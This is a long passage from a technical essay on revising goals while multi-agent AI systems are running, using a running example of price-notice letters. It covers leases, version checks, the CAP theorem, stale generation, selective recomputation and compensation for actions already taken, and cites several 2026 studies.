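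1. At 10:04:59 the register grants the mail service a lease on version 7 until 10:05:29.
2. At 10:05:00 the user's change arrives. The register records version 8, stops granting leases on version 7 and sends the new version to the mail service.
3. If the mail service acknowledges version 8 at 10:05:01, the register can stop waiting for it.
4. Without an acknowledgement, the register waits until its own clock shows 10:05:29.

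The mail service stops sending under version 7 when its own clock shows 10:05:28. If that clock is a second slow, the service stops at 10:05:29 by the register's clock, just as the lease runs out. If it is a second fast, the service stops at 10:05:27 by the register's clock and loses two seconds of sending time.

With this arrangement, the register never has to wait more than 30 seconds after a change. If the mail service instead used the lease until its own clock showed 10:05:29, the register would have to wait until 10:05:30, because one of them has to allow for the clock error.

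A clock error is dangerous if the register's clock runs too fast or the mail service's runs too slowly, by more than the allowance, because a letter can then go out after the register has reported to the user that none will. The opposite errors only cause extra lease renewals. Gray and Cheriton note that the clocks don't have to show the same time, as long as the difference in their speeds has a known limit. The register can then state the lease as a length of time. If the mail service counts 30 seconds from when it requested the lease, and its clock runs at most 1% slower than the register's, the register should wait about 30.3 seconds.

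The register must also honour its leases after a crash. The simplest way is to store the longest term it has granted and wait that long after restarting. The mail service must check the lease and hand over each letter in a single step, or it could pause between the two, as client 1 does in Kleppmann's example.

Gray and Cheriton delay the change itself until the leases have ended. A goal register shouldn't do that, because components that could have stopped at 10:05:00 would continue under version 7 for up to 30 seconds. It should record version 8 immediately and delay only the message that the old goal has ended. One component may then read version 8 while another later reads version 7 from its leased copy, which linearizability forbids, but this is acceptable because recording the change immediately stops more letters.

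Many letters can still go out under the old goal before a time-limited lease expires. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) points out that the number of unauthorised actions under an expiring permission can grow with the rate of action multiplied by the length of the permission. If the mail service were sending a backlog of finished letters at 10 per second, a 30-second lease could let 300 of them through. The paper proposes limiting the number of operations rather than the time. With a permission for 50 letters, the mail service could send at most 50 before asking again, however fast it worked. But a slow service might take an hour to send its 50 letters, so the register couldn't show the user when the old goal would end. A lease with both limits would bound both the number of letters and the wait.

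The same paper warns against treating revocation as instantaneous. When a system sends revocations immediately, most of the damage occurs after a revocation is sent but before it is acknowledged. For the mail service, that interval lasts from 10:05:00 to 10:05:01 if all goes well, and otherwise until the lease expires.

### When a component meets a higher version

Components can also pass the new version to each other. If every message carries a goal version, a subagent working on version 7 may receive a message marked 8 before it gets anything from the register. It should then update before doing anything else, as a Raft server does when it sees a higher term.

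Unlike a Raft server, a subagent needs more than the new number, since the 8 alone doesn't mention the EU. The rule for a component at version v that receives a message marked w is therefore:

1. If w < v, refuse any action in the message and reply with v, so that the sender can update.
2. If w = v, continue.
3. If w > v, stop starting new effects and fetch the current goal from the register.
4. If the register confirms a version higher than v, replace the old goal with the new one, check the work in hand against it, and only then continue.

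The component should fetch the goal from the register even if the message describes the new goal, since the sender may have no authority over the goal or may have attached the wrong number. If it can't reach the register, the component should stay stopped, because a higher number is a sign that its own goal is out of date.

If each component keeps its version number in permanent storage, this rule also gives the system monotonic reads, because no component goes back to a lower version. If stored plans carry version numbers too, the rule gives causal consistency for the goal. A subagent that reads the new country plan sees the number 8 and has to fetch version 8 before using the plan. The rule sets no time limit for learning of a new version, so a subagent that receives no messages while writing its German letters stays at version 7.

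Fetching the new goal also helps more than telling the model that something has changed. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) tested this in *When Agent Context Goes Stale* with 40 questions whose answers were in a set of files. In each task, the agent read a file with an altered fact, and the software then restored the original fact. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the restored file.

| What happened after the file changed | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
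|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| The agent got a notice that the file had changed | 26 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| The software updated the old text, or removed it and required a new reading | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

All three models answered every question correctly when the files didn't change, so the errors came from the outdated text. The test was artificial because every task included such a change, and the software detected only changes made through the agent system's own editing tool. Even so, the difference between the last two rows suggests that a subagent shouldn't acknowledge version 8 until the old goal is out of its context.

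An experiment in *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) supports giving the model the current policy before it decides what to do. In 240 cases, agents acting on a stored copy of an old policy took a forbidden action 120 times. When they reread the current policy first, they took one forbidden action and completed all 120 actions that the policy allowed. A version check after the rereading blocked forbidden actions but could also hold back allowed ones. Giving an agent one chance to correct a rejected proposal recovered fewer of the allowed actions than rereading the policy at the start.

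### When the network splits

Suppose the connection between the goal register and the mail service fails at 10:04:50. The user removes the EU at 10:05, but the mail service still has version 7 and a queue of finished letters. It can either stop sending or continue under the last goal it received.

No design for the register can remove this choice. Gilbert and Lynch, in *Brewer’s Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, proved what engineers now call the CAP theorem. The name stands for consistency, availability and partition tolerance, which they define as follows:

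- Consistency means linearizability.
- Availability means that every request received by a working node gets a response, with no limit on how long it takes.
- Partition tolerance means that these guarantees hold even if the network loses any number of messages between nodes.

By the theorem, no algorithm in an asynchronous network can implement a read/write data object that guarantees both availability and linearizability in all fair executions, including those where messages are lost. Nodes in an asynchronous network have no clocks and rely only on the messages they receive and their own computation. An execution is fair if every component that can take a step eventually gets to take one.

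The proof fits the price notices well, with the user and the register on one side of the broken connection and the mail service and its copy of the goal on the other.

1. The user changes the goal to version 8. Availability requires the register to complete the change, even though it gets no messages from the other side.
2. The mail service then asks its copy for the goal. Availability requires an answer here too.
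3. No message has crossed the connection, so to the copy this situation is identical to one in which nobody has changed the goal. It answers 7.
4. The change was complete before the mail service asked, so linearizability requires the answer to be 8. The system has broken one of its two guarantees.

Gilbert and Lynch proved the same result for networks in which nodes have clocks and every message either arrives within a known time or is lost. Clocks still help, because a node can tell from a missing reply that a message was lost. A system with clocks can guarantee linearizability whenever all messages arrive, and return old data only when some are lost. Without clocks, a system that always answers can't guarantee linearizability even when all messages arrive.

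The theorem is about reading and changing the goal, so the company still has to decide what the mail service should do when it can't get a current answer. Stopping is the better choice here, because it delays letters to customers in Canada, while continuing sends customers in Lyon letters that nobody can take back. Stopping might not be better for an agent that keeps a cooling system running. A system can also choose separately for each kind of action, for example by letting subagents draft letters during the failure while the mail service holds them.

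A lease combines the two options, since the mail service continues until the lease runs out and then stops. Gray and Cheriton describe a later version of the Andrew file system that relied on the server, without leases, to notify clients of changes. If the server couldn't reach a client, it let the change go ahead, and the client could keep using the old file until it next contacted the server, which it did every ten minutes. At 10 letters per second, the mail service could send 6,000 letters in that time.

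If the failure instead separates the user's app from the register, the app can't save version 8 and should tell the user that version 7 is still in force. In one of Gilbert and Lynch's algorithms, a node that gets no reply to a write in time confirms it to the user anyway, to stay available, and keeps resending it in the background. A user who saw such a confirmation would believe that the EU letters had stopped, even though no other component had received the change.

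The same algorithm also helps the system recover after the failure. A central node numbers each new value one higher than the last and sends the value and its number to every other node, repeating the message until each one acknowledges it. Gilbert and Lynch proved that once the network has gone long enough without losing a message, later reads can't return anything older than the last value written before that period began. The goal register could send out each new goal and its version number in the same way.

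### Changes during generation

A component can read the current goal and still act on an old one, because the goal may change while the model produces its output, which can take seconds or minutes. Khan's *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (June 2026) examines what can go wrong in this interval. It divides an agent's operation into three phases. In the read phase, the agent copies the shared data it needs and the list of available tools. In the generation phase, the model works out what to write and which tools to use. In the write phase, the results enter the shared store in one step.

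In Khan's main example, an agent reads that a trip is on 14 June and begins drafting a flight reservation. Meanwhile, the user moves the trip to 21 June through another agent. The first agent finishes its draft and books a flight for 14 June, although no part of the system has malfunctioned.

Khan calls this *stale generation*. It occurs when one agent's operation i reads an item c, another agent's operation j changes it, and

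read time of i < write time of j < write time of i

with the value that i read different from the value that j wrote. A subagent that reads version 7 at 10:04 and saves a letter for Lyon at 10:06 meets this definition.

An agent that reads a *snapshot*, an accurate copy of the shared data at the time of reading, can still save a result based on outdated data, which is called stale generation. Khan found an example of this with a model checker, a program that explores the possible states of a system. One agent reads an empty item at time 0, another writes a value to it at time 1, and the first saves its result at time 2, when its snapshot is out of date. The system must therefore also make sure the data hasn't changed between an agent's read and its write. It can lock the data during generation or check it again before accepting the result, and the two methods have different overheads.

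A check that runs only when an agent writes to the shared store can miss outdated advice. In 3 of 100 sessions with a common form of snapshot isolation, an agent read a support ticket and passed on its assessment without writing to the store. The ticket then changed, but the system had no write to check, so the next agent received an outdated assessment. A stricter form, serializable snapshot isolation, also checks agents that only read.

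Another failure, the *causal cascade*, begins when someone withdraws a result that other agents have already used. Khan tested this with a planner that wrote a plan, an executor that acted on it and a supervisor that could retract it. In 600 sessions across three models, the supervisor retracted 120 plans, with rates from 0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 44.5% for Llama 3.2. When Khan replayed each session without tracking dependencies, the executor's result remained in all 120 cases. With tracking, the system withdrew the result every time. This follows from the design, because the system records that the executor read the plan and cancels anything that depends on a retracted plan. The cancellation has to come before the work has any outside effect, such as sending an email.

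Khan arranges these failures in a chain of levels. Each level rules out one more kind of failure than the level before it.

| Level | Newly ruled out | Example with the price notices |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | All of the failures below can happen |
| L1 | Stale generation | A subagent reads version 7, and its result enters shared memory after the change to version 8 |
| L2 | Causal cascade | The orchestrator withdraws the country plan, but a schedule based on it remains |
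| L3 | Tool-effect reordering | A subagent asks to remove the EU from the list and then resume sending, but sending resumes first |
| L4 | Phantom tool | A subagent calls a mail tool that the company removed while the model was writing |

The order of the levels is partly a matter of choice, since the four failures could be ordered into 24 such chains. Khan proved that a design exists for each level but tested the designs to different degrees. Live agents used systems at L0 and L1, the L2 system ran on replayed sessions, and the complete L3 and L4 systems ran only on artificial schedules.

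Khan reproduced tool-effect reordering in LangGraph, using real model output but simulated tool delays. The task was to create a database, fill it in several steps and then open it to users. LangGraph started all the calls from one model turn together, so the fastest finished first. With GPT-4o mini, the effects occurred in the wrong order in 22 of 30 runs, and in some of these the system sent users to a database that didn't exist yet. The transcript still listed the results in the intended order. Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided the problem by making one call at a time.

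How often stale generation occurs depends mainly on whether agents share data that can change. Khan found it in 90 of 100 sessions in which agents shared a workspace, and in none of 500 sessions without shared changeable data. It was also absent from 600 recorded runs of existing multi-agent systems, but few of those had the structure needed for it to occur. A goal that a person can revise during the job is shared changeable data, so the price notices belong with the shared-workspace sessions. But Khan's main model has only one copy of the shared data, so its levels don't cover delays between copies of the goal register.

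The model also assumes that a language model always produces the same output from the same inputs. Khan's proofs about recorded reads and writes don't depend on this assumption, but it matters for deciding whether an outdated input changed the result, because a real language model might have written the same thing with the new input. Khan measured how often the result changed by rerunning agents with the new value. In a controlled task where agents assigned priorities to tickets, the decision changed in 150 of 200 cases. In recorded sessions, a reviewer's assessment changed in all 43 cases, while the output of an editor that wrote without relying on the shared document changed in none of 100.

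## Deciding which earlier work to keep

When version 8 replaces version 7 at 10:05, 9,000 of the 12,000 notices are still correct. A system that sorts the old work can err by keeping stale work, such as a finished letter to Lyon (*false acceptance*), or by discarding valid work, such as a finished letter to Toronto (*needless rejection*).

The orchestrator could easily avoid either error on its own. If it discarded everything, no stale letter would go out, but the subagents would have to rewrite thousands of good ones. If it kept everything, no work would be wasted, but customers in Lyon would get stale letters. A low rate of one error therefore means little without the rate of the other. For the price notices, false acceptance is the worse error, except with unsent drafts, which the mail service can still refuse.

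### Three ways to redo a job

The six tasks below show the choices. Suppose the orchestrator put them in this order, and the carrier offers a bulk rate for more than 10,000 letters.

| Task | What it relies on | State at 10:05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the letter template | The wording in the goal | Completed |
| 2. Count the letters | The full list of countries | Completed |
| 3. Write the Canadian letters | Canada's entry and the template | Running |
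| 4. Write the German letters | Germany's entry and the template | Running |
| 5. Proofread the German letters | The letters from task 4 | Waiting |
| 6. Order postage at the bulk rate | The count from task 2 | Waiting |

Version 8 no longer needs tasks 4 and 5. The count in task 2 is wrong because it includes the EU. Without the EU, only 9,000 letters are left, so the company has to order postage at the standard rate.

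A *full restart* discards all six tasks and redoes the template, the count, the Canadian letters and the postage. *Suffix recomputation* goes back to the earliest task that conflicts with the change and redoes everything from there, so it keeps the template but redoes the count, the Canadian letters and the postage. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) calls this approach earliest-conflict rollback. *Selective recomputation* redoes only what depends on the change, so it redoes the count and the postage and lets the Canadian letters continue.

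The suffix method loses the Canadian letters only because they come after the count in the list. It would have kept them if the count had come last. In the full job, task 3 stands for 90 tasks, so the order could waste a lot of work.

### How REVISE follows a change

REVISE, a system Qi and colleagues built for revising work while it runs, recomputes only part of a job when its records allow it. It treats the job as a graph without loops, with an arrow from each task to the tasks that use its result.

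1. Each piece of structured data that tasks share, called an *artifact*, has a version number. A revision names the artifact, its old and new versions, and the parts that changed.
2. A wrapper around the shared data logs every field that a task reads. If a task loops over a collection, the wrapper also logs that the task relied on which members the collection had. Each entry is marked as data or control. A *data read* supplies content, while a *control read* helps decide which task runs. The count of 12,000 is a control read, because the orchestrator used it to choose the bulk-rate task.
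3. REVISE compares the changed parts with the logged reads. The change at 10:05 removes members from the list of countries, which task 2 looped over, and deletes Germany's entry, which task 4 read.
4. It follows the arrows from the affected tasks. Task 5 is affected through task 4, and task 6 through task 2.
5. It gives each task one of five actions.

| Task | Action | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Template | Reuse | Keep the completed result |
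| 2. Count | Recompute | Run again under version 8 |
| 3. Canadian letters | Continue | Let the running task finish |
| 4. German letters | Cancel | Stop the running task |
| 5. German proofreading | Avoid | Don't start the waiting task |
| 6. Bulk postage | Avoid | Don't start it, and order standard postage after the new count |

These decisions are provisional because task 3 is still running and may read something else. Suppose it opens Germany's entry at 10:07 to copy the address format. Each task works from a fixed copy of the data taken when it started, so task 3 reads the entry from version 7. When it tries to commit, REVISE compares everything the task read with every change since that copy. Germany's entry appears in both, so REVISE rejects the letters. This rejection is needless because the address format hasn't changed, but REVISE can't determine that from a log of reads.

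The check at commit also confirms that the earlier results a task used are still current, and REVISE holds back outside effects until the check has succeeded. Revisions and commits share a lock, so the goal can't change halfway through. For an attempt x, the rule is

reuse(x) ⇒ valid(x) ∧ effectSafe(x)

REVISE may reuse an attempt only if the attempt's inputs and parent tasks are still valid and its effects are still permitted. If REVISE can't establish both conditions, it recomputes the task or blocks it.

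When the log is incomplete, REVISE redoes more work. If it can identify only the earliest safe point, it recomputes everything from there, and if it can't identify one, it restarts the job. Qi and colleagues measured this by hiding log records in 12,000 workflows. With complete records, REVISE redid 50% of the active work after a revision. With half the records it redid 81.7%, which is little more than a third of the saving, and with none it redid everything.

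### What REVISE saved

Qi and colleagues compared the results of 15,939 executions with a reference that followed the latest version. All of them matched, and no outdated output or effect got through. However, 15,000 of the executions came from one server load test, so the total is weaker evidence than it looks. The most demanding tests were 300 runs with awkward timing, such as a revision just before or just after a commit, or two revisions in a row. All the tests ran within a single process and didn't cover crashes or agreement between machines. A match shows that reusing old work didn't change the answer, but not that the answer was good.

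The researchers measured the savings on two existing applications, using the open model Qwen3-14B. One was built with LangGraph and the other with LLMCompiler, which runs a model's tool calls in parallel. The suffix method had the same dependency records as REVISE, so the difference in their results comes from how selectively each recomputes.

| Method | Model calls, LangGraph | Median time per request, LangGraph | Model calls, LLMCompiler | Tokens, LLMCompiler |
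|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full restart | 10.0 | 719 ms | 6.00 | 2,537 |
| Suffix | 7.8 | 711 ms | 5.19 | 2,482 |
| REVISE | 4.4 | 669 ms | 3.56 | 2,337 |

On LangGraph, REVISE made 56.0% fewer calls than a full restart and 43.6% fewer than the suffix method. On LLMCompiler, it made 40.6% and 31.3% fewer, respectively. The LLMCompiler figures come from 48 workflows with detailed records. In another 48 workflows without such records, REVISE restarted the whole job every time and saved nothing.

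Fewer calls didn't always mean much less work. On LLMCompiler, REVISE used only 7.9% fewer tokens than a full restart, so the calls it avoided must have been short. On LangGraph, REVISE used about half as much model time as the suffix method, but the median request finished only 5.9% sooner, a difference users would hardly notice. Branches of the job run in parallel, and the request has to wait for the slowest one it needs. Reducing work helps more when many requests compete for the same machines. At 30% above the servers' measured capacity, REVISE completed 5.43% more requests on time than the suffix method.

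The savings also depend on how much of the job the user's change affects. In replays of real code repairs, REVISE recomputed 13.5% less than the suffix method when a change affected part of a job with several files, but only 0.57% less when it affected everything. Local changes may be a minority in practice, as they were among the revisions from real coding sessions described earlier.

### What a record of reads leaves out

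Like the links in PlanFence, REVISE's log misses influences that nobody recorded, such as an earlier message that a subagent remembers.

An accurate log can also lack something that becomes relevant later. In an example from *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?* (Retinraj, 2026), an agent choosing a supplier finds that supplier A is eligible and never reads the records for B and C. If A later becomes ineligible, the log correctly links that change to the choice of supplier, but not to the alternatives.

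Retinraj tested how much this matters on 120 artificial workflows in purchasing, scheduling and resource allocation, changing the facts four times in each. A model extracted the dependencies from the agent's reads, and a repair step then redid the affected decisions using only the facts those dependencies led to.

| Method | Fully correct plans, GPT-6 Luna | Fully correct plans, GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
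| Recompute every decision | 99.4% | 100% |
| Recompute only affected decisions | 87.6% | 73.3% |

Sol had read fewer of the relevant records than Luna, which probably explains its lower score. On 30 of the workflows, Retinraj selected the same decisions but gave the repair step all the current facts. Sol's plans were then always correct, and Luna's were correct 89.2% of the time. This problem should affect REVISE less, because it reruns an affected task on the whole revised state, where the task can look up supplier B.

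*BoardroomAI* (2026), which lets people interrupt a discussion between agents, had similar trouble. In a pilot with 12 cases, it preserved everything the interruptions left unaffected but reached a valid new decision in only six. In the other six, it declined to decide because the affected parts alone didn't give it enough context.

Missing links did far more damage than false ones. When Retinraj deleted about 30% of the dependencies, no plan was fully correct after an update. Adding a false link from every decision to a field that later changed increased the number of decisions Luna had to review per update from 5.87 to 9.53, but didn't reduce its accuracy. A system should therefore record a link if it is unclear whether a task relied on something.

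Even a complete record causes needless rejections, because a change to something a task used doesn't always make its result wrong. Anand (2026), in *Impact Is Not Invalidation*, measured this with 604 claims about Python libraries, each written as a test that had passed. After a change to the code, 151 of the claims were false. The tool pytest-testmon, which records the lines of code that each test runs, flagged 131 of these and missed the other 20, for which it had no record. It also flagged 185 claims that were still true.

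### Asking a model what the change affects

A model can recognise that a code change doesn't affect a claim. Anand showed Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, an inexpensive model, each claim with the code change and asked whether the claim still held. The model wrongly flagged only 28 claims as false, but it missed 43 of the 151 that were false. When Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, did the check, 97% of its flags were right.

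The wording of the question mattered more than the choice of model. When Anand asked only whether the change preserved the code's behaviour, all five models tested flagged well over half of the claims, and at most a third of those flags were right. An orchestrator should therefore ask "is this letter still correct?" about each piece of work, rather than "is this a big change?". Needless rejection would still be common where few claims become false. Anand chose a sample in which a quarter of the claims had become false, but at the natural rate of about 2%, only 17% of Flash-Lite's flags would be right.

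*Apodex 1.1* (2026), a technical report by the Apodex Team, describes training a model on tasks in which a user interrupts running work with messages including corrected facts, new priorities, new files, changed deadlines, questions about progress and unrelated questions. The model learns to decide what a message changes, what remains valid, and how the work should continue.

If the user asks how many letters have gone out, the lead agent should answer briefly while the subagents carry on. If the user wants Canada done first, it should edit the shared task board. A message that materially changes the objective or the required results starts a new task contract, and the system carries over whatever is still valid. Leaving out the EU would probably count as such a change. The board records which tasks depend on which, so a failed premise invalidates only the tasks that rest on it. The model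 still has to decide which entries the message affects. The Apodex Team scores finished work and general process quality in its evaluation, but does not score these decisions separately.

Models tend to misjudge whether a change affects earlier work when the two are several steps apart. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this on 50 cases in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*. In one example, an agent plans a review for 3 p.m. on Friday because the user is free, and the user then mentions a flight that afternoon. The message doesn't mention the review, but the review can no longer take place.

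A model with the full history but no dependency graph rejected 29% of valid items. Its F1 score, which combines missed items and false alarms into one number out of 100, was 64.2 when the affected item was one step from the change and 25.7 at three or more steps. The researchers' own system, StateGraph, scored 82.7 and 75.1 at the same distances. It rejected 5.2% of valid items and missed 10.8% of those it should have rejected.

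StateGraph also relies on a model, but uses it for a narrower task. For each possible link, the model judges whether a conclusion would still hold if its premise were no longer true. Code then follows the links and keeps any conclusion that has other support. For example, if the orchestrator ordered a French translation of the template for customers in France, the translation is kept if customers in Quebec need it too. When Wang and colleagues removed the check for other support, needless rejections rose from 5.2% to 21%. They wrote the 50 cases themselves and used only one model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, so the exact rates may not carry over to other work.

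A system can also use both judgement and recorded links between steps to decide which work to keep. *CohortFlow* (Chen, Serapio and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that selects patients for medical studies. A model turns the user's correction into a structured change. The system then applies fixed rules, reusing a completed step only if its definition is the same, its result is still available, and every step before it is also reusable.

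The researchers tested how well an 8-billion-parameter model interpreted 126 corrections this way, compared with rewriting the whole specification. The accuracy of individual requirements was about the same, with F1 scores of 77.0 and 76.4. CohortFlow made 38.1% fewer model calls and handled corrections to running work 44.3% faster, but it used 16.5% more tokens in total because each call needed a longer prompt. It did worse on eight deliberately ambiguous corrections, asking for clarification on one, compared with four for the full rewrite. A dependency graph can't repair a misunderstanding at that stage, so if the model took "EU" to include Norway, the system would follow the links correctly but discard the wrong letters.

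For the price notices, this division of labour makes sense if the user confirms the structured change before the system applies it. The links can then identify the affected work, and a model can check whether any flagged drafts are still usable. The model shouldn't approve flagged drafts for sending on its own, because Flash-Lite missed more than a quarter of the false claims in Anand's test, even when it was asked about each claim.

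### How much work to redo together

A system also has to decide how much work counts as one unit. Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, propose using each computation that produces a saved result, such as a plan or a memo. They call the record of these computations and their dependencies *execution lineage*. Each computation v has an identity

k_v = h(σ_v, x_v, {k_u : u ∈ pred(v)})

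where h is a hash function, σ_v is the specification of the computation, x_v stands for its inputs, and the k_u are the identities of the computations whose results it uses. If k_v is unchanged, the system restores the saved result exactly. If it has changed, the system runs the computation again, along with everything that depends on it.

For this to work with the price notices, x_v should contain only the parts of the goal that a task needs. If it contained the goal's version number, every identity would change at 10:05 and the system could not reuse any earlier work.

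Rosen and Rosen tested the method on a memo about expanding telehealth. In one test, they updated material on staff recruitment that was unrelated to the memo. Their system left the memo unchanged in all three runs. An ordinary agent given the old memo and all the current material rewrote the memo in every run and added recruitment material in two. When the agent also received a description of what had changed, it still added recruitment material, this time in all three runs.

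In the other test, the researchers added a budget limit to the criteria behind the memo. Every method produced a memo that respected the limit, but only execution lineage kept the memo fully consistent with the intermediate documents. It took 73.6 seconds, compared with 38.7 for the ordinary agent, because it updated the documents one after another. These results come from three runs per method on a single subject, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how often it would help.

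Under this method, a computation may read only the inputs it has declared. This prevents much of the influence that a log can miss, but someone has to specify the dependency graph correctly.

The size of each unit affects how much valid work the system discards, as with RETIRE's groups of work. If one task wrote letters to both Canada and Germany, its identity would change at 10:05 and the system would discard the Canadian letters too. With one task per letter, the system could keep every valid letter, but it would have to maintain 12,000 records.

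Even with well-chosen units, the formula can cause unnecessary work. Suppose someone corrects a spelling mistake in the notes for the letter template, and the new template is identical to the old one. Every letter still gets a new identity, because the formula uses the identities of earlier computations rather than their results. The system could avoid rewriting the letters by comparing the two templates first, though a model seldom writes the same text twice.

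## Effects already made and work left half finished

A version check stops later effects but does not undo earlier ones. Suppose the mail service had confirmed 3,000 of the 12,000 notices by 10:05, including 600 to EU customers.

| | Outside the EU | In the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed as sent by 10:05 | 2,400 | 600 |
| Not confirmed | 6,600 | 2,400 |

The 2,400 letters already sent outside the EU need no correction, and the other 6,600 still have to go out. But 600 EU customers now have a letter that the user no longer wants them to have.

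Some work under the old goal is also half finished. One subagent has reserved sending capacity at the mail service for the French letters. Another had entered the new price in the customer database for 60 of 100 Spanish customers. The request from 10:04:58, with letters to 100 customers in Italy, has had no reply.

### Four classes of action

The kind of action determines how much of this the company can repair. Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes by their effect on the outside world.

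| Class | Definition | Example | Cost if the action conflicts with the new goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | It changes nothing outside the agent | Reading a customer's record | None |
| Reversible | An exact inverse exists | Saving a draft, which the system can delete | The cost of the inverse, usually small |
| Compensable | No exact inverse exists, but a later action can make the result acceptable | Sending a letter that a correction can follow | The cost of the compensation, always above zero |
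| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | Deleting the only copy of a record | The system can't fully meet the new goal |

Zhai and colleagues use "idempotent" only for actions that change nothing. Engineers normally call an action idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a price to €12 is idempotent in that sense, although it changes the database.

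They conclude that reversibility limits an agent's flexibility, since no planner can unsend a letter. This limit follows directly from the definitions. Deciding which class an action belongs to is harder. Zhai and colleagues count an email as compensable, while Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, a system for controlling agents' tool calls, treat it as irreversible. Either can be right for the 600 letters, because the class depends on why the user changed the goal, which nobody knew when the letters went out. A correction is enough if the company has only postponed the price change in the EU, but not if the new price was meant to stay confidential there.

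Tools rarely come with this information. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined 98,291 tools that servers offer through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between models and tools. The protocol has four optional yes-or-no hints, such as whether a tool is read-only or destructive, but none can describe how to compensate an action or check whether it took place. About 26% of the tools had no hints at all. That share rises to 47% when one publisher is excluded, which supplied 45% of the tools and filled in every hint. For now, a company has to classify its tools itself.

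Zhai and colleagues also try to use a task's tools to predict how hard the task is to revise. They define the reversibility ratio ρ as the share of available tools that are idempotent or reversible, and conclude that a run of n actions contains on average at least (1 − ρ)n actions with unavoidable costs. This doesn't follow, because ρ doesn't measure how often the agent uses each tool. Suppose an agent can read a record, save a draft, delete a draft and send a letter. Then ρ is 3/4, and a run of 100 actions should include at least 25 with unavoidable costs. But if the agent reads and drafts for 98 steps and sends two letters, at most two actions have such costs. The bound holds only if the agent uses its compensable and irreversible tools at least in proportion to their number. It also counts letters to Canada, which need no correction after this revision because they don't conflict with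 it.

### Rolling back to the earliest conflict

When a revision arrives after n steps, Zhai and colleagues have the agent keep the first k steps and discard the rest. The cost is

C_comp(k+1…n) + C_waste(k+1…n)

where C_comp is the cost of compensating the discarded steps and C_waste is the work lost with them. They make three assumptions:

1. The first k steps fit the new goal exactly when every compensable or irreversible action among them is still valid.
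2. Going back further never lowers the cost of compensation.
3. Going back further never lowers the amount of wasted work.

Let step i be the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new goal. By the theorem, k = i − 1 gives the lowest cost. The first assumption prevents the agent from keeping step i, so k is at most i − 1. Under the other two, a smaller k never lowers the cost. Zhai and colleagues also claim that no other k does as well, but their assumptions allow ties.

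The rule is easy to apply, because the agent only has to go through its actions in order until it finds a conflict. But it is the best rule only among those that cut the run at a single point. If the first of the 3,000 letters went to Lyon, that letter would be the earliest conflict, and the algorithm would compensate it and everything after it, including the 2,400 letters the user still wants. Customers in Toronto would get corrections to letters that had no errors. A system that follows dependencies, as REVISE does, would send only 600 corrections.

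The first assumption also does not cover stale plans. Saving the country plan is a reversible action, so the search for conflicts skips it. If the orchestrator saved the plan before the first letter went out, the plan remains after the rollback and still lists France.

### StreamBench

Zhai and colleagues tested the rule on StreamBench, a benchmark they built from three jobs of 12 to 15 steps: planning an event, arranging a trip, and publishing a report. The tools were simulated, and each was already labeled with its class. The 1,008 main runs used DeepSeek-V3, and a separate copy of the same model scored each result from 1 to 5. The five main methods had 144 runs each.

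| What the agent did about the revision | Quality | Wasted actions | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the final goal from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77,100 |
| Rolled back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136,800 |
| Undid everything and started again | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116,600 |
| Added the revision to the goal and carried on | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Ignored it | 1.99 | 0 | 110,000 |

Rolling back gave nearly the same quality as a full restart with 14.6 times fewer wasted actions. Much of that ratio comes from the benchmark's design. Each revision arrived immediately after the agent's first compensable action and contradicted it, so rolling back discarded only about one action. In a separate test with a scripted stand-in for the model, the revisions that arrived latest led to 2.1 wasted actions with rollback and 7.7 with a restart, a ratio of under four. Rolling back also used 17% more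 tokens than a restart, despite wasting fewer actions.

For revisions that narrow the goal, the kind closest to leaving out the EU, rolling back scored 2.72, compared with 1.92 for adding the revision and carrying on. This is the best evidence that undoing earlier effects helps, but the benefit depends on how well the model can replan. In a smaller test with Claude Haiku 4.5, rolling back scored 2.07, no better than ignoring the revision, while restarting scored 2.48.

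### Sagas and the 600 letters

The idea of compensation comes from the *saga*, which Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed in 1987 for database transactions that take a long time. An ordinary transaction keeps its data locked until it ends, so a long one holds up everyone else. A saga divides the work into steps T₁ to Tₙ, each of which commits separately and has a compensating step C. If the saga fails after step j, the whole history is

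T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

Compensations run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. Other users can see each step as soon as it commits, so compensation offsets its effects without erasing them.

A saga compensates all its completed steps because the whole saga has failed, but after the change at 10:05 only the 600 letters need compensating.

Even a perfect correction can't undo what people have already done in response to the original action. If a customer cancelled their contract after reading a notice that was later corrected, the contract stays cancelled. Trofimov and Novikov call this *phantom compensation*, and the only general defence they find is to control when outsiders can see an effect.

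Someone also has to choose the compensation. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for relying on a model to find both the compensating operation and its inputs, since the model may make them up. The mail service could avoid this by storing the matching correction when it sends each letter.

A stored correction still needs authorisation before it is sent. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, treats any compensation as a separate operation that needs its own authorisation. This matters for the price notices because a correction to Lyon is itself a letter to an EU customer, which version 8 excludes. The orchestrator should tell the user that 600 letters have gone out and ask whether to correct them. If the user agrees, the corrections can become a separate goal with its own version number.

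Few agent systems offer anything like this. *Always-On Agents* surveys 435 works, of which only 27 include any way to roll back. None measures how well a system rolls back tool effects after the authority behind them has lapsed.

### When the check refuses the cleanup

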